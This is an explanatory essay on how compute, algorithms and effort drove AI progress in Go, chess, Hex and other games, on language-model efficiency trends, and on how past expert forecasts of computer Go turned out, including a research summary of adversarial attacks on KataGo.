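AlphaGo Zero still needed data, but it could produce its own by using a lot of computing power. It played 4.9 million games against itself, about thirty times the number of human games that DeepMind had taken from KGS. According to NVIDIA's *Doing More with More*, a set of slides on large-scale training, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move. At about 150 moves a game, that comes to more than a trillion simulations. A laboratory with enough computing power to do this didn't need human games, but it's much less clear that a hobbyist with one computer could have done without them.

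### Effort

Effort is the hardest of the three to adjust for, because no experiment varied it. Brundage pointed to the expertise of AlphaGo's team as well as its size. Some members, including David Silver and Aja Huang, were experts on computer Go. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing program for Atari video games to Go.

He concluded that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend set by small teams with small machines, but that observers should have expected some jump once a large company made a serious attempt. He couldn't say whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for resources, because nobody had modelled one. Only one or two researchers at Facebook produced Darkforest's rapid improvement, so at least the first part of the progress didn't take a large team.

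### Why exponential inputs gave steady gains in Elo

In the AlphaGo experiment, multiplying the hardware added points to the program's rating. Chess programs have followed the same pattern for decades. Ed Felten pointed out on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that computers and algorithms had improved exponentially while the ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line, by about 50 points a year. He concluded that AI performance can improve less than exponentially even when the inputs improve exponentially.

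Part of the reason is that each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the computation needed. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with 10 possible moves in every position. Looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six ahead takes 1,000,000. If each extra move of foresight adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises with the logarithm of computing power.

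Readers objected to Felten's argument on the grounds that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Under Elo's formula for expected scores, a lead of d points gives the stronger player odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year, which is exponential growth. Sarah Constantin had described games this way on her blog, srconstantin. She thought exponential growth in data and computing power brought exponential improvement in raw performance.

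Felten replied that changing the scale can turn any straight line into an exponential, or the reverse, so the question is which scale is natural. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced, 200 points apart. These are good reasons to describe chess skill in Elo points, but they don't show whether a 200-point gain represents as much progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom, or how to compare either gain with progress in another field.

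Other readers thought that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, had made the old trend irrelevant. Felten put its rating at about 3,500, only 100 points above the best conventional program, and argued that chess was close to a ceiling anyway. A player that makes a mistake in one of every two games would at least draw the other game against a perfect opponent. It would therefore score at least 25% overall, which puts it no more than about 200 points behind. Research by Ken Regan suggested that perfect play would rate about 3,600. By either estimate, progress in chess would soon have to level off.

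### Controlled experiments on Hex

DeepMind's experiment varied only the hardware used in play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) also varied the compute, or total amount of calculation, used in training. Jones studied Hex, a two-player game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board by placing pieces on it. The rules are simple, and a researcher can make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

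Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program could play perfectly on boards this small, so he used it as a fixed point for the ratings. Training all the networks took about 500 GPU-hours.

On every board size, the best rating for a given amount of compute followed a curve of the same shape. Below some minimum, the networks played no better than chance. Above it, the rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The results on small boards also predicted the results on larger ones. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump when a network learned some key idea, but he found no such jumps.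 He cautioned that this might be peculiar to Hex.

He also noticed that, on the rising part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. A very simple model gives the same figure. Let each player draw as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and let the highest number win. A player with n draws against an opponent with m wins with probability

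n / (n + m) = 1 / (1 + m/n).

With twice the draws, this is 2/3. The Elo formula gives the same value when d = 400 × log₁₀(n/m). So if a player's odds are proportional to its compute, its rating rises by exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

This lets us check the claim that returns, measured in odds, are proportional to inputs. Hex gained 500 points per tenfold increase, which is slightly better than proportional. AlphaGo did much worse once it had eight GPUs, gaining 54 points per doubling, or only 180 per tenfold increase. At that rate, ten times the hardware multiplies the odds of winning by less than three.

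Training compute can also replace compute used during play. In Jones's experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in search during a game. AlphaGo's successors showed a similar trend. Without any search, the 2016 policy network rated 1,517, while AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055, not far below the version that had needed 176 GPUs to beat Fan Hui. Zero's network also had a better design, so the gain didn't come from training compute alone.

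Connect Four and Pentago show results similar to those for Hex, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a check on whether such results come from programs inflating their ratings by playing their own relatives. When the ratings used only games with at least one player based on a game solver, which excluded games between two AlphaZero programs, the relation between network size and strength was almost unchanged.

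### How much of the historical gain compute explains

Thompson and colleagues estimated the returns to computing power from historical records instead of experiments. They collected the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 Go programs, mostly from 1990 onwards, and fitted a straight line of rating against the logarithm of computing power.

| Source | Compute that varied | Elo points per tenfold increase | Odds multiplied by |
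|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, chess | in play | 242 | 4.0 |
| Thompson and colleagues, Go | in play | 246 | 4.1 |
| Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo with 8 to 280 GPUs | in play | 180 | 2.8 |
| Jones, Hex | in training | 500 | 18 |

Thompson and colleagues converted Go ranks into Elo ratings with a European table, so a point on their scale may not equal a point on DeepMind's chart. Still, in both chess and Go, the odds of winning grew more slowly than computing power.

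Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings in chess and 49% in Go. These figures overstate the share of progress that compute caused. Software and hardware improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to hardware alone also captures much of the effect of better software. According to the paper, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have matched Kasparov, several years before Deep Blue did so with a supercomputer, so software must account for far more than the remaining 12% in chess.

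Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by citing engineers' tests in which the same software performs better with more computing power. These tests show that computing power helps, but not how much of a historical trend it explains. For Go, even the correlation is loose, since ratings typically differed from the trend line by about 400 points. A program's hardware is therefore a poor predictor of its strength.

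### Measuring algorithms with performance held fixed

One way to isolate the effect of algorithms is to fix a level of performance and measure how much less computation later methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. They used 79.1% accuracy as AlexNet's level, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less computation to reach that level, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend of falling hardware costs, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

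They also estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level at Go about a year later with an eighth of the compute. They warn against comparing this directly with image recognition, because the Go estimate covers a short period and the work of one research group.

Even these measurements depend on small choices. If the original AlexNet had stopped training once it was within half a percent of its final accuracy, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu's later estimate for computer vision, as given in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5, compared with about 1.7 a year for AlexNet-level accuracy.

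The method has a more serious limitation for judging AlphaGo, because it can only measure gains made after some system has reached the chosen level. Hernandez and Brown guess that simply scaling up DeepMind's Atari program to match AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute, or more. A comparison that begins with AlphaGo leaves out that saving, which would be AlphaGo's own contribution to efficiency. They therefore think the method underestimates progress in algorithms, perhaps by a large factor.

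### Language models

Estimates of yearly efficiency gains for language models, the systems behind chatbots, range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. The low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It includes only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. It estimates gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year by fitting a line through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that an earlier model has already reached.

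Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come out in between, at about 6-fold. They give each model a single capability score C, based on many tests, and relate it to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that factor is exp(1.77), or about 6.

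The uncertainty is large because k is inside an exponential and there is little data to estimate it from. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and the team had only three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models each. The first two families give efficiency gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but the third, LLaMA 3.1, gives 20-fold. The team doesn't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs and had no strong reason to drop it. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

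The formula also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is probably false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a higher accuracy. An efficiency figure is therefore of little use without the amount of compute it applies to. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes the related point that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed a lot of compute to show their benefits. AlphaGo's networks fit this pattern well, since they were of little use without GPUs.

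In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called MIRI's high figure an overestimate. Developers may have tuned recent models to the tests, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. Recent models also tend to reason at length before they answer, so they need less compute to train but more to run, much as in Hex. Still, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, agreed in the same discussion that 3-fold is too low for catch-up progress. A 3-fold rate for pre-training is compatible with a much higher rate for all of training, because they measure different things.

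Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain called "algorithmic" could come from better training data. If so, estimates of this kind mix the effects of algorithms and data, which Brundage wanted to separate in AlphaGo's case.

Growth in compute is much easier to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models grows about 5-fold a year (90% confidence interval 4-fold to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects these runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, companies would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

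Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so their contributions can be compared on a logarithmic scale. With compute growing 5-fold a year, it would account for about 60% of the combined growth if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, a little under half if efficiency grew 6-fold, and under 30% if it grew 60-fold. Capability scores suggest a similarly mixed split. Ho and colleagues find that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. But their range for the algorithmic contribution is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so algorithms could account for anything from a fifth to nine tenths of recent progress.

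## How quickly the same methods mastered other games and tasks

In the early 1990s a program called TD-Gammon taught itself backgammon through self-play and reached a superhuman level. Researchers then tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers, with much less success. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that many people concluded the method only worked in backgammon, perhaps because the dice made the program explore positions it would otherwise have missed. AlphaGo's methods could also have turned out to work only in Go.

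Between 2013 and 2022, programs matched or beat strong humans at a wide range of games. Most of these programs used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and training makes those that lead to a higher score more likely. The table also includes poker and protein structure prediction, where the best programs worked differently.

| Task | Date | Training | Comparison with humans |
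|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 7 games | Dec 2013 | 10 million frames | better than an expert player on 3 games |
| Poker, two players | Jan 2017 | about 15 million processor-core hours | beat four professionals over 120,000 hands |
| Chess | Dec 2017 | 4 hours to pass the program Stockfish | none; 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Dec 2017 | under 2 hours to pass the program Elmo | none; 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
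| Dota 2 | Apr 2019 | 10 months, about 770 petaflop/s-days | beat the world champions 2–0 |
| Poker, six players | July 2019 | 12,400 core hours over 8 days | won money from professionals over 10,000 hands |
| StarCraft II | Oct 2019 | 44 days, 32 TPU chips per agent | rated above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Atari, 57 games | Mar 2020 | up to 78 billion frames per game | above a standard human score on every game |
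| Protein structure prediction | Nov 2020 | about 11 days on 128 TPU cores | none; close to laboratory measurements |
| Stratego | Apr 2022 | about 5.5 billion self-play games | won 42 of 50 ranked online matches |

(A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so the Dota 2 program took about 7 × 10²² calculations to train.)

### What the comparisons with humans mean

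"Human level" means something different in almost every row. Atari researchers usually report

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play),

so a program that does as well as the human tester gets 100%. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first program to exceed 100% on all 57 games in the standard set. They acknowledge that the human scores may be well below what people can achieve, so the result doesn't show that Agent57 would beat the best human at each game.

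The chess and shogi results come from AlphaZero, which never played a human in these tests. Chess programs had been beating world champions for twenty years by then. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program that started with only the rules could overtake programs that experts had refined for decades. AlphaZero did so within hours, but it used 5,000 TPUs to play practice games in parallel. A single chip would have needed over two years to play as many games as AlphaZero did in its four hours of chess training. Those hours also exclude the years DeepMind had spent developing the method on Go.

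Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. Libratus, the program in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, beat its four opponents between 11 and 30 January 2017, according to *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a rival program. Its average profit was 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Libratus worked out its strategy with game theory and no neural networks. Its win therefore shows that poker was within AI's reach around 2017, but not that AlphaGo's methods had spread to poker.

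Pluribus, from Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, played six-player poker. In its main test, described in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, it faced five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of fifteen. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* calls a very high rate. The table's computing-power figures come from Carnegie Mellon University, where both programs originated. By those figures, Pluribus needed about 1,200 times less computation than Libratus to prepare, even though its game had more players.

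The results in video games come with more caveats. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one "hero". OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions with only 17 of the 117 heroes available and without some of the items (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It received the state of the game as a list of numbers instead of reading the screen, and hand-written rules decided what it bought.

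OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human teams often quit when they were losing, and 3,140 of the wins ended that way. The program won 99.0% of the remaining games.

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units at once. DeepMind's program AlphaStar played the full game through a limited camera view and at a restricted speed. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues had it play anonymously on the official online server, where it reached the top league with each of the game's three races. That ranked it among the best few players in a thousand, but didn't require beating the champion.

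Stratego is a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached third place in the all-time rankings of an online Stratego site, so it too played at expert level but was not clearly better than the best human.

Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's folded shape from its sequence of chemical building blocks. People can't do this well by hand, so predictions are compared with shapes measured in the laboratory. In a blind contest in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered anything above about 90 comparable to an experiment.

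### How long it took

Large laboratories that applied deep learning to one of these tasks usually reached the level of strong humans in two or three years. The first deep networks for Go appeared in 2014, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind helped release a StarCraft II research environment in 2017 and had a grandmaster-level program in 2019. AlphaFold first entered the protein contest in 2018 and decisively won the next one in 2020.

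Progress beyond human level was less uniform. AlphaGo went from about level with the best players to far beyond them in about a year and a half. Brundage found that Atari programs were roughly at human level only around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016 their average normalised score was around 600%, though a few games pulled the average up and the median was much lower. OpenAI Five surpassed the world champions within a single ten-month training run, although OpenAI had worked on simpler versions of the game earlier. But AlphaStar and DeepNash stopped at expert level, and their developers published no later version that was clearly better than every human.

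These times probably make AI progress look faster than it was. The table includes only tasks that somebody mastered, and laboratories publicise their successes. A fair average would also count the projects that failed or are still going.

### Time in the human range

AI Impacts has measured progress over a longer period, by counting the years AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. It found that this took about 50 years in chess, and that AI took about 21 years to reach a high professional level in StarCraft (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). For Go, Grace (2020) gives over 30 years (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

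AlphaGo's rapid rise is consistent with that. On the scale used earlier for handicap games, a beginner at 30 kyu is 38 grades below the top professionals, so at one grade a year the climb takes 38 years. Programs covered the last four grades, from Zen's level in 2011, in about five years, close to their average speed. The last stretch seemed sudden because it was short and because few people outside computer Go had paid attention to the earlier ones.

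The start and end dates are both uncertain. Grace infers from rough estimates that programs had passed beginner level by 1987, but doesn't know how much earlier, so 30 years is a minimum. She chooses 2017 as the end date. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie that May don't prove it was the stronger player. But AlphaGo Zero later beat the May version 89–11, so if the May version could beat Ke more than 11% of the time, she argues, Zero should have beaten him more than half the time.

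The range of human skill is also wider at some tasks than at others. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that image classifiers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then only 3 more to reach that of a trained one. Almost everyone can recognise everyday objects, so training adds little, whereas an untrained person can barely play Go. When AI crosses the human range quickly, it may therefore mean only that people don't differ much at the task.

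For some tasks, nobody can date when AI crossed the range of human skill. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that began with the same question, found that developers test some programs only against experts. StarCraft's starting point is hard to judge for another reason. The game went on sale in 1998 with a computer opponent, so AI Impacts counts about zero years to reach the level of an untrained human, but that opponent could see information that a human player couldn't.

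The measure also mixes the difficulty of a task with the effort people put into it. Hobbyists and small groups wrote the Go programs for most of those 30 years, so we can't infer from the long crossing time how quickly a well-funded team would have crossed the same range.

### What made some tasks quick

**An exact simulator** lets a program practise under the conditions it will later face. The rules describe chess completely, so what AlphaZero learned from millions of simulated games applied fully to real ones. A simulator also makes very long practice feasible. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to beat the human score on every game. At Atari's 60 frames a second, that is 41 years of continuous play. The paper's own program needed 390 million frames, or 75 days. Two years of research had cut the practice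 by a factor of 200, but it was still far more than a person would need.

**A clear score** matters too, and Atari shows that it needs to come often. All 57 games have exact simulators and a score on the screen, yet two of the best programs before Agent57 beat the human score on only 51 and 52 of them. On the others they often learned nothing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may need hundreds of moves to earn the first point. In *Skiing*, the player loses five seconds for every missed gate but finds out only at the end of the run, so a program can't easily tell which of its many moves was the mistake.

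Agent57 dealt with the first problem by giving itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. For the second, it learned a family of strategies that differed in how much they explored and how far ahead they valued rewards, and it chose among them during training. These solutions took until 2020, seven years after the first Atari results. The simulators and many of the researchers were the same throughout, so the delay is better evidence that frequent feedback matters than a comparison between unrelated tasks would be.

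Developers can sometimes supply the missing feedback themselves. A game of Dota lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go, so OpenAI rewarded its program for collecting resources and killing opponents as well as for winning. DeepMind used human games to start AlphaStar off with sensible strategies. A beginner that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and it would almost never find the right sequence of thousands of steps by chance. In a simplified test, AlphaStar's rating was 1,540 with all its human data and 149 with none.

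**Complete information** turned out to be the least important of these features. Chess and Go players can see the whole board. Poker, Dota 2, StarCraft and Stratego hide some information from players, but programs still reached a high level in all four between 2017 and 2022. Hidden information made the work harder, and researchers had to change their methods, but it didn't delay progress by decades.

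A simulator isn't always necessary. Instead of practicing in one, AlphaFold 2 learned from a large stock of correct answers, the roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over half a century. Its developers could also check each prediction against a measurement.

### Driving and housework

If these features matter, progress should have been slower on tasks that lack them, and in driving it was. In 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. In 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but only within set service areas, and companies are still expanding city by city. Google's well-funded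 project therefore took 11 years to reach a limited public service, while most of the games took two or three years.

Developers of self-driving cars use simulators, but a simulator has to imitate other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and nobody has a complete set of rules for how they behave. The rare events that matter most are the hardest to simulate. Practice on real roads is slow and can kill people.

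Household robotics has gone more slowly still. Companies have begun to sell humanoid robots for the home, but the household robots in wide use in 2026 are still mostly single-purpose machines such as vacuum cleaners. Soft, tangled things like laundry are hard to simulate accurately, every home is different, and there is no ready-made score for how tidy a kitchen is. Practice with real robots is also slow, and they would break things as they learned. A hundred robots working day and night would need five months to collect as much experience as Agent57 needed for its slowest game.

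Both cases fit the explanation but don't prove it, because people looked for reasons only after they knew that progress on these tasks was slow. The tasks also differ from games in how reliable a system must be to count as a success. People rightly saw OpenAI Five as a triumph even though it lost about one in a hundred finished games, but a taxi that crashed on one in a hundred trips would be unusable. Some of the extra years in driving therefore went into removing rare failures, which developers of game-playing systems mostly didn't have to do.

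### One method or one system

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of its three games. The copies shared a learning algorithm, a network design and nearly all their settings, but not what they learned. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a trained shogi network can't play Go well. The Atari programs also learned each game from scratch.

Brundage had drawn this distinction in 2016. He thought the progress so far had been in general methods for building narrow systems, which needn't bring anyone much closer to a general system. A general system would have to carry over what it learned from one task to another, and he thought no one had yet achieved the equivalent of AlphaGo in that area. He also said it was difficult to say whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant that was very good with language after training it on huge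 datasets.

Language models made the distinction much less sharp. Developers train one network on text on almost every subject, and users describe a task in words, sometimes with a few examples. The same network can translate a letter, write a program or explain a contract without further training. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this approach widely known in 2020, four years after Brundage wrote.

This also makes it harder to say how quickly AI mastered a task. AlphaZero needed a new training run for each game, with a definite beginning and end. A language model may already be able to do a task before anyone tests it, so the date of "mastery" can depend on when someone wrote the test.

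Developers still give language models extra training in particular skills. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. AI mastered games quickly because they offered a clear score and easily repeated practice, and these tasks offer both. One system now performs many tasks, but it doesn't necessarily improve at all of them at the same rate.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

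By any rating, Go programs had mastered the game by 2017. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues beat one of the strongest Go programs using other programs that most amateurs could defeat (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

The researchers targeted KataGo, the best freely available Go program, which learns through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers.

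The first attack worked only against KataGo with little or no search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer Go scoring rules. This was arguably a technicality, and the team blocked the attack with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass.

The second attack is harder to dismiss. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The attack won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when it examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

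A 97% win rate would normally mean a lead of about 600 Elo points, which would make the attacker by far the best Go player in the world, but amateurs beat it. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent would also beat a weaker one, which is false for this attacker. Grace's argument about Ke Jie relies on the same assumption. It was probably safe there because both versions of AlphaGo were trying to play Go well, but a win rate against one opponent isn't always a good guide to results against another.

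### Attempts at repair

The weakness looked easy to fix, because a person can explain it to a novice in a few minutes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing the dangerous rings. In the second, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo, for nine rounds. Both repaired versions could reliably beat the original attack, so the researchers trained new attackers against them.

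| Repaired program | New attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, Dec 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions, Dec 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | 81% | 512 |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% | 65,536 |

The 91% attack used a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and the rules against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing them. All the other attacks were variations on the ring. These variations look almost the same to a human player and are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one didn't work against the next.

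The repairs reduced how often attackers won, especially when KataGo searched more. But the attacks that won 91% and 81% of the time used only about 5% of the computing power that had gone into the programs they beat, so defending still took much more computing power than attacking.

For the third repair, the team replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes images differently. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to the same ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that plays only against opponents with its own blind spots is unlikely to discover them.

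AlphaStar's developers had anticipated this problem. They trained some agents purely to find weaknesses in the main ones, because simple self-play in StarCraft can produce a cycle in which each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. Even so, Vinyals and colleagues note that their anonymous matches didn't measure how AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and study it. OpenAI's public games came closer to such a test, and 29 of the 3,193 teams won at least once.

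KataGo is still far better than any human in ordinary play, and nobody had noticed how serious the weakness was until researchers built a program to look for it. The studies therefore don't refute the claim that Go programs made enormous progress, but that progress was in average performance against opponents who were trying to play well. A system can improve very quickly on that measure and still fail in ways a beginner could avoid, which is much more serious in a self-driving car than in a board game.

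## What experts forecast, and how their forecasts turned out

Reports of AlphaGo's victories often said that experts had expected computers to take another ten years, or even a hundred, to beat top human players at Go. But each figure comes from one person's remark to a reporter.

### Forecasts about Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Hut was a fan of the game, not an AI researcher, and he said "may". He was probably right about the programs of the day, which he thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat after a few months. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* later repeated his forecast, as did the reporter who had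 first heard it, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted.

The ten-year forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. In the spring of 2014, just after Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone head start, a journalist writing for Wired asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. Go programs had once improved by a stone a year, a rate that would have closed the gap in four years, but they had hardly improved since 2012.

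David Levy had a much better record. In 1968, as Scottish chess champion, he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. He later correctly predicted that a program would first beat the reigning world chess champion in 1997. His forecast for Go was about 2035. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, written before the Lee Sedol match, he admits the mistake and explains that he didn't see how programmers could extract knowledge from strong Go players, who often can't say why one position is better than another. AlphaGo's developers didn't need to extract it, because their networks learned from the games themselves.

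Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted the date more accurately. In 2007 he forecast that Go programs would beat the best human players in about ten years. He expected them to use the same kind of search as Deep Blue, and he thought Monte Carlo methods would play no significant role. AlphaGo won about when he predicted, but its search was a Monte Carlo method.

People sometimes also cite a poll of winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. It took place in June 2012 at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which 33 winners were due to attend. During a panel discussion, the moderator asked the audience how long it would take computers to beat the best Go players, working down from 90 years in steps of ten. Only one man chose less than ten years, and people laughed.

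This was a poor poll, taken by a show of hands in a hall. Many people didn't vote. Some seem to have understood "50 years" as "within 50 years", and others as "about 50 years from now". Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had also just told the audience how over-optimistic his colleagues had been about chess around 1980. His own forecast for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late. The man whose answer in the poll was right gave an odd reason for it, which had to do with progress in analysing facial expressions.

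The next table compares these forecasts with the date of the Lee Sedol match, and adds the two trend extrapolations described earlier.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | maybe a hundred years or more | at least 81 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | about ten years | 1 year too late |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | four years | 1 year too early |
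| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | maybe ten years | 8 years too late |
| Nick Bostrom | 2014 | about a decade | 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | five years at most | none |
| David Levy | up to 2016 | about 2035 | 19 years too late |

Bowling's forecast is known only because Brundage asked him for it at a conference. Bowling had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, so he knew how quickly programs can master a game. Brundage also mentions that game-AI specialists at a gathering about a year before the Fan Hui result generally agreed that Go programs would improve faster if Google or a similar company made a serious effort.

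Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go before AlphaGo. People looking for quotations afterwards can pick the ones that make its success seem most sudden, such as "maybe ten years" rather than "five years at most". He also thought the surprise of real experts, such as Coulom, was weak evidence of a jump, because forecasting research had already found that even simple models tend to beat intuitive judgement.

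Experts' surprise is weaker evidence of a jump in AI progress the more often ordinary progress also surprises them. If a jump would surprise them 90% of the time and ordinary progress 60% of the time, their surprise multiplies the odds that there was a jump by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

### Earlier optimism

Earlier forecasts supported Thompson's warning. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would cause an explosion of scientific progress around 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

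Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources of many such predictions and found that later writers had exaggerated some of them. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other plain errors. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as flexible manual work and face-to-face service.

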